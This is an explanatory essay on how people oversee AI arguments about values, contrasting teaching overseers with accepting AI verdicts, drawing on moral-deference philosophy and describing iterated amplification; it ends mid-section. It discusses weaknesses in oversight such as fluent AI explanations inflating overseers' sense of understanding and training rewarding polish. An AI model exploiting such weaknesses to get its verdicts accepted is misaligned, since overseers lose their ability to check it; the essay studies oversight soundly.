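# Teaching AI's overseers or asking less of them: two responses when people can no longer evaluate an AI's arguments about values

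## What are the two responses to overseers falling behind?

Companies that build AI systems, and the people who use them, depend on *overseers*, people whose judgment approves, corrects or trains those systems. During training, raters compare a model's answers, and their preferences shape the next version. Once the model is in use, an engineer decides whether to accept code it wrote, or an official decides whether to follow its advice. Much of the research treats oversight as a source of training signals, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer of a system in use is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

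Overseers don't need to be able to produce the work they evaluate. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog points out that recognizing that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy is easier than doing it at his level. The problem starts when overseers can no longer evaluate the work either. The *competence gap* is the distance between what an AI system can argue and what its overseer can evaluate.

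In software, overseers are already falling further behind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying that he barely looks at raw code any more. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before the work becomes too hard for experts to follow. In philosophy, AI is less far ahead, if it is ahead at all. Bentham's Bulldog's untested impression is that current models are better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, and few overseers are doctoral students in philosophy.

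People can respond to overseers falling behind in two ways. In *oversight by understanding*, they use AI to explain, teach and assist until the overseer can evaluate the argument and can base approval on their own grasp of the reasons. In *oversight by verdict*, they let the overseer base approval on a conclusion, a summary or signs that the system is reliable, without grasping the reasons. Researchers use the term *amplified oversight*, or *scalable oversight*, for any use of AI to help people supervise AI that surpasses them, including both kinds of help.

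### Why value arguments are harder to oversee than code or forecasts

A *value argument* is an argument about what is good, right or worth pursuing, which no experiment can settle. An overseer who cannot follow a piece of code can at least run it, and one who cannot follow a forecast can wait to see whether it comes true. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes the essay in his own name, examines harder cases that fall between these and ethics: long-range forecasts, political judgment and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. Releasing a future model would be too dangerous a way to test the argument that it will not kill everyone. But people can grade similar arguments, such as older forecasts whose dates have passed or safety cases for lower-stakes deployments. A method's record on those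 gives some reason to trust or distrust it on the case in hand.

In philosophy, and especially in ethics, no later event will show whether an answer was right. People can observe how moral opinion shifts and where it settles, but the settled opinion may be wrong. An overseer can still catch a contradiction or a false factual claim that an argument depends on, but neither check helps with an argument that is consistent, has its facts right and starts from the wrong values.

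Carlsmith also leaves open the possibility that ethics may have no objectively right answers. In that case, a good answer is one that people would endorse on reflection, and he calls the skill of reaching such answers "human-like philosophy". This would make the competence gap worse in ethics than in mathematics. A proof stays correct even if nobody can follow it, but people who can no longer evaluate ethical arguments would lose part of the standard for a good answer, as well as their means of checking whether an answer meets it.

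### Must people answer the hard questions first?

How much this matters depends on how many such questions a good future needs answered. Wei Dai, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), holds that it needs a lot of them, and that people find them hard. He could at first think of only three ways for AI to go well in this respect:

- People solve the important philosophical problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI.
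- People solve *metaphilosophy*, meaning that they come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
- The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people to do it.

Others later suggested two more. Humanity could halt technological progress after AI arrives but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years on the questions, perhaps with AI's help. Or AI systems could be *corrigible*, meaning open to correction by their users, and protect the users who care about philosophy until the questions are answered. Dai thinks any of the five would be hard to carry out without something going wrong, because of competition, poor coordination and unreliable human judgment.

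One reader dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that when people work on a problem for some time and every plausible approach looks difficult, the problem is probably difficult. This is weak evidence, since few people had tried. Another reader raised a stronger objection, that a pretty good future may need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai granted a significant chance that people will get lucky in this way but did not want to rely on it.

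Carlsmith answers arguments of this type more fully. He agrees that a good future probably requires getting questions such as consciousness and which beings count morally right, but he denies that anyone must settle them now or even know how people will settle them. He argues that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time without disaster, and that a mistake ruins the future only if it permanently sets civilisation on the wrong path. An unsure AI that is not working against its users can often just ask. He allows exceptions. Early decisions about space colonisation or global governance may be hard to undo, and people will face the question of what counts as manipulation as soon as they start working with very capable systems.

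In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and that amplified oversight has so far been underwhelming and faces special difficulties in philosophy. He also argued that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while lagging in philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop.

Carlsmith seems to have the stronger argument about timing, but his answer gives the overseer more to do. If people don't settle the questions in advance, they have to judge the answers as they arise, and an AI that asks for guidance needs someone who understands its questions. People have to make these judgments whether they take a long pause for reflection or rely on a corrigible AI.

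### An invented example

Suppose that a public body has computing capacity for digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run as software. It can run a million exact copies of one contented mind or three hundred contented minds that all differ. Its AI adviser recommends the three hundred, because a million exact copies count morally as one life. The case is invented. The adviser argues as follows:

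1. The value of a life lies in the experiences it contains.
2. Only content distinguishes one experience from another.
3. The copies run the same program on the same inputs, so their experiences have the same content. Together they have one set of experiences, and every copy after the first adds nothing.

If one such life is worth *v*, ordinary addition makes the copies worth 1,000,000*v* in total and the varied minds worth 300*v*. The adviser counts the copies as worth only *v* in total, so the varied minds rank higher.

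The reasoning is coherent, but its weak point is the second premise, a contested claim about the mind that sounds like a definition. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. No measurement could decide, since both sides agree about the physical facts. Bostrom argues for two experiences and calls this view Duplication. On the opposing view, Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, so a person who cared only about suffering would have no reason not to do it. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks quite likely, every possible brain state already exists somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

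He also argues that in a universe that large, some unlucky observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation and wrongly read 3.1 kelvin, but far more read the true 2.7. That majority is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence of the true temperature. If each distinct experience counted only once, there would be no such majority.

Arnold Zuboff (1990) defends the adviser's premise in *One Self*. He imagines a person and a duplicate who exchange their bodies bit by bit. At no stage does the person seem to switch places, yet by the end the two have in effect switched. Zuboff concludes that a single person had both bodies throughout. Bostrom answers that there are two streams of experience from start to finish, however one describes the swap.

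Some intuitions also count against Bostrom's view. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines that humanity lives in a simulation run as a hundred synchronised copies. The operators, short of money, can either keep one copy for certain or take a 1% chance of keeping all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Dai would keep the certain copy and attributes this to an intuition that extra copies add little, though a commenter noted that risk aversion would lead to the same choice. Dai also asked whether someone might accept that there are two experiences but deny that two identical ones are worth twice as much as one. An overseer who refutes the adviser's second premise has therefore not yet refuted the adviser's conclusion.

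### What oversight can ask of the overseer

How much of this dispute the overseer ever meets depends on what the overseer has to do. The demands run from heavy to light.

| What the overseer must do | What the overseer sees | What becomes of the second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the argument unaided | The whole argument, objections such as Bostrom's and as much AI teaching as they want; then they put the AI away | They must say why anyone would believe it and what else it implies, copied pain included |
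| Check each step | The premises and inferences, one at a time | It gets a decision of its own, but a hurried checker may wave it through as a definition |
| Pick the better of two cases | One AI's case that the copies count once and another's that they count a million times | It comes up if the opposing AI attacks it |
| Read a summary | "The copies' experiences are identical, so the extra copies add nothing" | It takes up half a sentence, with no hint that philosophers dispute it |
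| Accept a verdict | "Count the million as one", perhaps with a confidence figure | It is out of sight |

Explaining and checking belong to oversight by understanding, while summaries and verdicts belong to oversight by verdict. Choosing between two cases can be either. It is oversight by understanding if the overseer sides against the adviser because they have grasped a reason, such as the copied pain, and oversight by verdict if they side with whichever AI is more fluent.

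*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a more familiar classification, based on when people step in. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, one *on the loop* watches for exceptions, and one *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall results. The classification doesn't specify how much the person understands. Someone in the loop can approve every recommendation the adviser makes without understanding the reasons for it.

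Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) come closer to the distinction that matters here in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They ask anyone who decides on deploying an AI system to label each part of the safety argument. The label is "direct grasp" if the person can reconstruct and defend that part, and "warranted deference" if they cannot but know what role it plays and can give grounds for trusting those who produced it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not grasp and marks whether the decision depends on each item. In the copies example, the public body could safely list the engineering that keeps the copies synchronised as something it takes on trust. It could not simply do the same with the second premise, because the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues would have the body resolve the gap in its understanding,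 justify its deference or decline to decide. They have tried the method on paper, using a fictional robotics company and the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but have not yet given their tests of understanding to real decision-makers.

Oversight by understanding tries to help the overseer understand an AI's arguments well enough to evaluate them. AI systems can teach the background, break an argument into parts or look for its flaws, but the overseer has to spend time and effort learning. Someone then has to test whether the overseer really understands, and some arguments may be too hard to convey through any teaching.

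Oversight by verdict accepts that the overseer understands little of the argument and looks for other grounds to trust the answer, such as the system's record, agreement among independent systems, or thorough checks on a small sample. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, by its own description, already builds software with automatic reviews, and people step in only for exceptions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires oversight to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning. A track record can supply much of that reliability for code, but value arguments have no track record, for the reason Carlsmith gives.

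One way around the obstacle is to judge AI systems by their record in other fields. Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman to train several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those systems on questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but warns that right answers in ethics may depend on starting intuitions, and that success in physics or forecasting may not select for the right intuitions. For example, an adviser with a flawless forecasting record could hold either view about the copies.

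## What is it to understand a value argument, and is a correct verdict enough without it?

Suppose the adviser is right about the copies, and the public body approves its recommendation because the adviser has an excellent record in other fields. The official who signs the approval then has a true moral belief and some grounds for it. Philosophers use the term *moral deference* for adopting a moral conclusion because a trusted source holds it, without seeing why it is true. They disagree about whether the official still lacks anything important, which depends partly on what understanding would add.

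### Six abilities and six questions

The philosopher Alison Hills gave a detailed account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). On her account, a person understands why a moral claim *p* is true if they judge that *p*, judge that *q* is the reason why *p*, and have six abilities that connect the two. Some of these abilities involve a second claim and reason, *p′* and *q′*, from a similar but different case. Hills considers each ability necessary and suspects that together they are sufficient.

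In the copies example, *p* is the claim that the million copies count as one life, and *q* is the claim that their experiences all have the same content and that only a difference in content could distinguish them. An examiner could test each ability with a question.

| Ability | What an examiner could ask the overseer |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of *p* | Which premise takes the adviser from identical programs to a single set of experiences? |
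| Explain *p* in one's own words | Why does the second copy add nothing? Answer without the adviser's phrases. |
| Infer *p* from *q* | Here are the premises without the recommendation. If one life is worth *v*, what are the million copies worth together? |
| Infer *p′* from *q′* | Suppose each copy listens to different music. Does the argument still count them as one? |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | All you know is that the million copies count as one. What would make that true? |
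| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Someone who accepts the adviser's premises says that copying a brain in severe pain creates no further pain. Why would they say so? |

An overseer who has memorised a good summary could probably answer most of these, but the questions about music and pain are harder to prepare for. Each is a *transfer test*, which asks a person to apply what they have learned to a new case without help. In the music case, the copies no longer count as one while the music plays, because each has an experience that the others lack. On the adviser's premises, then, a small change in what the copies hear could greatly raise their total value. An overseer who works this out has found a reason to doubt the argument without anyone pointing it out.

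Hills treats understanding as *factive*, meaning that nobody can understand why a claim is true if the claim is false. If Bostrom is right that two identical brains have two experiences, then nobody understands why the million copies count as one, however well they answer the questions. Full marks would show only that the overseer understands the adviser's argument, and the examiner may not know whether its conclusion is true either.

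An overseer therefore also needs to be able to notice when a reason fails to support a conclusion, an ability missing from Hills's list. An examiner could test for it by presenting a faulty version of the argument. This version could, for example, replace the premise that only content distinguishes experiences with the weaker claim that no copy could tell which copy it is. The overseer should notice that the conclusion no longer follows.

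### Knowing without understanding

Knowing that a claim is true takes much less than understanding why it is true. An official who trusts a reliable adviser might know that the copies count as one but be unable to answer any of the examiner's questions. Even hearing the reason may not be enough for understanding. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa discusses an example from Hills. Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her. Hills thinks that Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong but does not understand why, since she cannot say what follows for fish or for animals kept in better conditions. An overseer who has read only a one-line summary of the copies argument is in much the same position.

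Sliwa agrees that Mary is better placed than Eleanor but thinks this is just because Mary knows more. Mary has researched how farmers keep and slaughter animals, so she knows how and why the farming is cruel. For Sliwa, understanding why something is wrong is knowing enough about why it is wrong, and how much is enough depends on the context.

The disagreement affects how an AI would have to teach its overseer. If Sliwa is right, the AI could supply the missing understanding by telling the overseer more. If Hills is right, the overseer has to practise, because understanding involves abilities, and abilities such as swimming or cycling are hard to acquire from a description. Practice seems the safer choice for oversight, since it also gives the examiner something to observe.

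Hills and Sliwa also disagree about whether someone can gain understanding by luck. Hills imagines a pupil who happens to have the only accurate textbook in the class. The pupil reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills argues that the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but does not know why, since almost any other copy would have misled them. Sliwa replies with a case in which someone looks at an apple-shaped box and believes there is a red apple in front of them. By chance, a red apple is hidden inside. They have used their eyesight and formed a true belief, but they have not seen the apple. In the same way, she argues, the pupil has used their moral reasoning and reached a true belief without achieving understanding.

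This matters for oversight because overseers often get their facts from the AI they supervise. If Hills is right, an overseer could answer every question well while relying on claims that the AI got right by luck. Someone has to check the facts separately, even when the overseer understands the argument.

Sliwa also objects that Hills's account leaves out people who cannot put their understanding into words. A person may understand why sexual harassment is wrong, perhaps from having experienced it, without being able to explain it. That person would fail an examination made up of explanations. The objection matters little in the case of the copies, since no overseer has lived as one of a million. It matters more for value arguments about illness or poverty, where overseers with relevant experience may see what is wrong with an argument before they can explain it.

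### Feeling that one understands

An overseer's sense of having understood an argument is poor evidence that they have. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and crossbows, and natural phenomena such as tides and rainbows. After trying to explain in detail how some of these worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

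The illusion is strongest for explanations of how things work. Adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately, according to *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), so general overconfidence doesn't account for the result.

A fall in someone's ratings of their own understanding does not show exactly what they have failed to understand. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. An overseer who has just struggled to explain a sewing machine might therefore lose confidence about the copies argument too, even if they had understood it. An examiner should score the explanation and give little weight to how confident the overseer feels before or after giving it.

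Rozenblit and Keil tested people's understanding of mechanisms, so applying their result to value arguments is an inference, though a plausible one. An overseer can read the adviser's three short steps in a few seconds and feel that they have understood them. Fluent explanations from an AI might strengthen that feeling, which experiments can test.

Expertise may not protect people from this illusion either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists have it about their own explanations. But Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, uses similar evidence to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Lay understanding is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and scientists' understanding may not be very different, yet science works. Requiring overseers to have no gaps in their understanding would disqualify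 everyone. It is more reasonable to require that they understand the premises the decision depends on, which is close to Barrett and colleagues' rule.

### The argument against moral deference

If a verdict is correct, why should an overseer need understanding as well? Hills's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults have strong reasons to acquire moral understanding and to use it when they decide what to do.
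2. People who accept a moral verdict on trust neither gain moral understanding nor use it.
3. So adults have strong reasons not to accept moral verdicts on trust.

The argument is about what Hills calls *pure* moral testimony, a moral claim given without reasons, such as "Count the million as one." She doesn't object to asking whether fish feel pain, which is a question of fact, or to taking moral advice and thinking it over.

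Hills gives two main reasons for valuing moral understanding. One is that it allows people to judge new cases correctly. The other is that an action has *moral worth* only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She borrows Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the first shopkeeper's action has moral worth. Hills adds a third who means well but gives correct change only because someone said it was right. That shopkeeper does the right thing but, in her view, does not respond to what makes it right.

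The concern with moral worth has limited force in oversight, because digital minds mainly need the decision about them to be correct and have no obvious interest in whether the official who makes it deserves credit. The ability to judge new cases matters much more than moral worth, because an official who knows only the verdict about the million copies will not know what to do when the copies start to hear different music.

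The conclusion also may not follow from the two premises. In *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), the philosopher Richard Chappell grants that understanding is valuable and that testimony gives people knowledge at best. He argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal but does not show that anyone would understand more by disregarding it. An overseer can accept a verdict and still try to understand it later, and the value of understanding is a reason to do so.

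*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) questions whether testimony has to leave people without understanding. A friend who says that an action would be wrong because it would be cruel can give the listener a reason as well as a verdict. People also learn physics from testimony, in textbooks and lectures, though reading may not be enough to make someone understand it.

Hills allows exceptions to the rule against deferring to others on moral questions. In *Moral Testimony* she compares people who lack moral understanding with people who lack self-control. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to copy them. Likewise, some people should exercise their own moral judgment, and others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism and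 racism but is bad at recognising the less obvious cases. Jones thinks Peter should accept the judgment of the women he knows, and Hills counts people with his problem among the exceptions. An overseer who knows that their judgment about digital minds is poor has a similar reason to defer.

### The arguments for moral deference

Sliwa argues that relying on moral testimony cannot be wrong in general, because people do it when they take ordinary advice. A couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards the wedding. A journalist asks a friend whether it would be a lie to say little to her family about a dangerous trip. Neither seems to do anything wrong by accepting the friend's answer, though each is relying on someone else's moral judgment.

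Hills had already distinguished advice from testimony in her 2009 article, arguing that people assess advice for themselves but simply believe testimony. Sliwa thinks the distinction fails in both directions. The couple may do better to simply believe the advice they get, because they save money if the richer parents pay more, and further thought might only help them rationalise the answer they want. Sensible people also assess testimony about facts. For example, a patient should not simply believe a doctor who recommends a spoonful of cyanide for a headache.

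The worry about self-interest applies to overseers too. If running three hundred minds would cost the public body less than running a million copies, its officials have a financial reason to agree with the adviser. Their own reflection may then be less trustworthy than the judgment of someone with no stake in the outcome.

Some cases of moral testimony do seem disturbing, as when a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa argues that the trouble is his ignorance of something so obvious, and that asking is the best thing he can do about it. In other cases people have bad reasons for asking, such as wanting someone else to blame, a familiar temptation in public bodies. In Eleanor's case, Sliwa thinks the problem is that thoughtful and well-informed people disagree about eating meat, so a generally reliable friend may not be reliable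 on this question, and another equally reliable friend might have said the opposite. She compares it to buying a Monet whose authenticity experts dispute, where the owner cannot settle the matter by picking one expert.

By this standard, the official should not accept the adviser's verdict about the copies, because Bostrom and Zuboff have both thought hard about the question and disagree. So one of the main defenders of moral testimony gives overseers little support on the questions where they would most want to rely on AI. An AI far better at philosophy than either man might deserve more trust than they do, but the overseer would need some way to tell that it was better.

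David Enoch's argument, in *A defense of moral deference* (2014), goes further and makes deference a duty in some cases. He summarises it in a draft, *Moral Deference*:

1. Other things being equal, people are morally required to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes deferring to a moral expert lowers that risk.
3. So deferring is sometimes morally required.

When someone acts wrongly, the harm usually falls on other people. Suppose an official makes the right decision 60% of the time and could follow an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, the official who insists on deciding alone will make about 200 more mistakes. It would be hard to justify these mistakes to those who suffer from them by pointing to the value of the official's own moral understanding.

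Enoch also explains why deference feels wrong even when it is justified. He argues in *Moral Deference* that moral judgments often come with emotions about particular things, such as one animal's suffering, rather than about "whatever is wrong" in the abstract. A person who defers may care about doing right without feeling anything about what makes the action right. He sees this unease as part of a wider unease about *opaque* moral evidence, which supports a conclusion without revealing the reasons for it. An AI's verdict with a confidence figure is opaque in this sense.

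Enoch's argument is strong for someone who only has to make the best decision, but an overseer also has to check the adviser. The official is supposed to catch the adviser's mistakes, whereas Sliwa's couple are not supervising their friend. An official who always defers will catch none, so other things are not equal, in Enoch's terms. If a fault in the adviser affects thousands of decisions, an overseer who can spot it might prevent more harm than the adviser's greater accuracy does. That depends on the overseer being able to find such faults without rejecting too many correct answers.

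### Why deference seems odder in ethics than in science

Few people object to trusting an astronomer about eclipses, but relying on someone else's moral judgment often seems strange. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's argument that this contrast is awkward for *moral realists*, who believe there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinions. If some of these facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. The strangeness might be easier to explain on views that deny such facts, since an expert would have nothing to discover.

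The contrast gives only weak support to those views. Sliwa notes that simple versions, which treat moral judgments as expressions of emotion, can explain why deference seems odd but cannot account for moral disagreement. Sliwa also notes that more sophisticated versions allow people to learn moral norms from one another. Carlsmith's suggestion that good answers are those people would endorse on reflection leaves room for experts too, since an adviser might be unusually good at predicting what people would endorse.

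Andow, in *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, reports a study in which people thought differently about testimony on moral and descriptive matters. Philosophers have not agreed on an explanation. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, defends a moderate pessimism about moral testimony but argues that all the major explanations fail, whether they appeal to understanding, emotion, virtue or autonomy. Overseers therefore have some reason to be cautious about moral verdicts, but no agreed account of when that caution applies.

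### How could an overseer tell which adviser to trust?

Enoch's argument requires a source that is more reliable than the overseer, and Barrett and colleagues accept deference only when the decision-maker can give grounds for trusting the source. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) examines what such grounds could be. He considers a novice who has to choose between two disagreeing experts and lacks the time or ability to become an expert. The novice cannot use their own opinions on the subject to decide who is right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and track records.

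Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could tell whether it was true, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to. After enough successes, novices can infer that the specialist has knowledge they lack, but this kind of check will never be possible for the copies.

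An overseer could still test the adviser on easy moral questions, such as whether gratuitous cruelty is wrong. McGrath argued in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) that deferring to moral experts seems odd because they are difficult to identify. As Sliwa reports her reasoning, people have no independent access to the moral facts, so they can check someone's answers to controversial moral questions only by reasoning morally themselves. Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so the problem gives them no reason to prefer it to someone else's. She adds that people can't check anyone's eyesight without using their own senses, yet they rightly trust eyewitnesses. In her view, it is enough for trust to have reason to think that someone is reliable on the question at hand, for instance because they have given reasonable answers to related questions.

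Sliwa's reply works well for a friend's advice about a wedding, where most people can recognise reasonable answers to related questions, but less well for the case of the copies. Bostrom and Zuboff presumably agree that cruelty is wrong, so a test of easy questions would not distinguish between them, or between two AI systems that took their sides. Such a test could only rule out an adviser with badly distorted values.

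Credentials have a similar problem. Goldman points out that a degree or licence shows that established experts think someone has mastered the field, so its value depends on those experts. Hills notes that ethics has no accredited or universally recognised experts who could certify others. A public body could ask a panel of philosophers to rate its adviser, but the panel would also disagree about the copies and might be no better than other overseers at following a much more capable system.

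Agreement among several advisers looks more promising, but Goldman shows that it can be worthless. Let *H* be the claim that the million copies count as one life. When two advisers, X and Y, both accept *H*, the overseer should update as follows:

odds of *H* afterwards = odds of *H* before × P(X accepts *H* | *H* true) / P(X accepts *H* | *H* false) × P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts *H*, *H* true) / P(Y accepts *H* | X accepts *H*, *H* false)

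Invented numbers can illustrate Goldman's reasoning. Suppose that the overseer starts at 50% confidence in *H*, and that X would accept *H* with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. X's agreement raises the overseer's confidence to 70%. If Y is equally reliable and reaches its view independently, Y's agreement raises it to about 84%. But if Y follows X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the last fraction is 0.8/0.8, or 1, and confidence stays at 70%, however many more advisers like Y agree.

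In *When experts disagree*, David Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general, and argues that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation still holds whenever Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, but an overseer would have difficulty finding out whether this is the case. Copies of one AI model are clearly not independent advisers, and models from different companies may share training text and therefore mistakes. People can measure how often two systems go wrong together in forecasting, but not in ethics, where they don't know which answers are wrong.

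Evidence of bias is easier to find, even for values. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. An overseer can find out who built the adviser and whether they would profit from its recommendation, though an unbiased adviser can still be wrong. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is much harder for a novice to detect. If most human writing undervalues digital minds, every adviser trained on it might do the same, and comparing the advisers would not reveal it.

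Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice's belief. In *direct* justification, the novice comes to see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. In *indirect* justification, the novice judges how well each expert argues. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other has no answer, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are unreliable signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can display both without knowing more. The problem is worse with AI systems, because developers train them on raters' preferences and can end up rewarding polish.

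Direct justification amounts to oversight by understanding. For value arguments, overseers have some evidence about bias, weak evidence from agreement and performance, and almost no usable evidence from credentials or track records. Goldman assumed that the novice had to remain a novice, but if AI could teach overseers enough to assess the decisive premises directly, they would depend less on all of this evidence. Otherwise, the case for deferring on contested moral questions would be much weaker than the case for deferring to a good astronomer.

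### Would the values be the overseer's own?

Even a perfectly reliable verdict might not be enough. According to Hills, the philosopher Robert Howell accepts that people can gain moral knowledge from pure testimony but thinks that gaining it this way is bad for their character. Howell thinks virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, which he calls *subjective integration*. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that they should give a lot of money to the needy may not feel moved to give any. They may not see for themselves that giving is right, and the new belief may be unconnected to their other beliefs.

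Hills has a related ideal, the virtuous person who is "her own moral compass". Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes her contrast between this person and someone who merely has access to a compass. An official with a reliable adviser is in the second position. The official would have no way to work out what is right if the adviser became unavailable, or to notice the difference if someone changed it.

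A failure of integration can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the official accepts that the million contented copies count as one life but is still convinced that copying a brain in severe pain would be terrible. The adviser's premises contradict that belief. An official who does not notice the conflict may apply the premises in decisions about contented minds but ignore them in decisions about suffering ones.

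Hills replies to Howell that testimony need not leave beliefs isolated or people unmoved. Someone who learns from testimony that they should help the needy may find that this fits everything else they believe, and may start to care about helping. Moral intuitions can be isolated too, since a person can "just see" that something is permissible without connecting it to any other belief. A person can also trust a reliable source first and integrate the new belief with their others later.

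The reply is convincing for a person with time to reflect, but an official who has to approve the next recommendation may never get to the later steps. Postponing reflection would also be a bigger problem if Carlsmith's suggestion about good answers is right. An adviser might correctly predict what people would endorse, but those people could confirm the prediction only by reflecting for themselves.

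## Does iterated amplification raise the human overseer's understanding?

An official who cannot assess the adviser's second premise could ask for help with it. *Iterated amplification* uses this kind of help to train AI. A person aided by copies of the current model supervises the next model, and the process repeats. The aim is to train AI on tasks too large for anyone to judge alone, which would not necessarily improve the person's own understanding.

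### How the training works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the scheme for tasks such as setting economic policy, where people can neither demonstrate good work nor judge it quickly enough to train a model. It works as follows:

1. A person receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers it. The person asks several more, choosing each in the light of the earlier answers.
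3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to predict the person's final answer directly from the original question.
5. The improved model replaces the copies, and the cycle starts again.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(*M*) as a person answering questions with access to a model *M*, which is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(*M*). At first *M* gives useless answers, so the person can answer only what they could have answered alone. Once *M* has learned to answer those simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which *M* then learns to answer too.

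The scheme rests on two assumptions, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the defence of a computer network. The first is that people can identify the parts of a task, such as considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. The second is that they can do the smallest parts themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

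The model has to learn what makes an answer good from how the person divides questions and combines answers, because it gets no separate measure of this. When someone compares two designs for a transit system, copies of the model can estimate costs and delays, but the person still has to decide how to weigh the benefits and which risks to accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these value judgments along with everything else, and they expect it eventually to help with the weighing too.

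The experiments involved no people. A program divided the questions, which came from five algorithmic tasks. In one task, the model has to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated many times. To find an item's position after 32 shuffles, the program asks where it is after 16, and then where an item starting from there would be after 16 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model that learned from the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the dividing program for each task, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

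Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. But the experiments do show that amplification can make a system more capable without its supervisor understanding any more than before. A program that halves the number of shuffles understands nothing, yet the model it supervised learned to answer questions that the program could not have answered efficiently by itself.

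### What one person in the tree would see

This training approximates an ideal called *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question by delegating parts of it to copies of themselves, who can delegate in the same way, without limit. Christiano once called it the best way he knew to precisely specify someone's "enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged that it had plenty of problems.

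Real training can reach only a finite version. Suppose that each person has 15 minutes and asks five sub-questions, and that there are six levels of delegation below the first person. The number of people is then

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

Together they think for about 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, but each of them sees at most 15 minutes of it.

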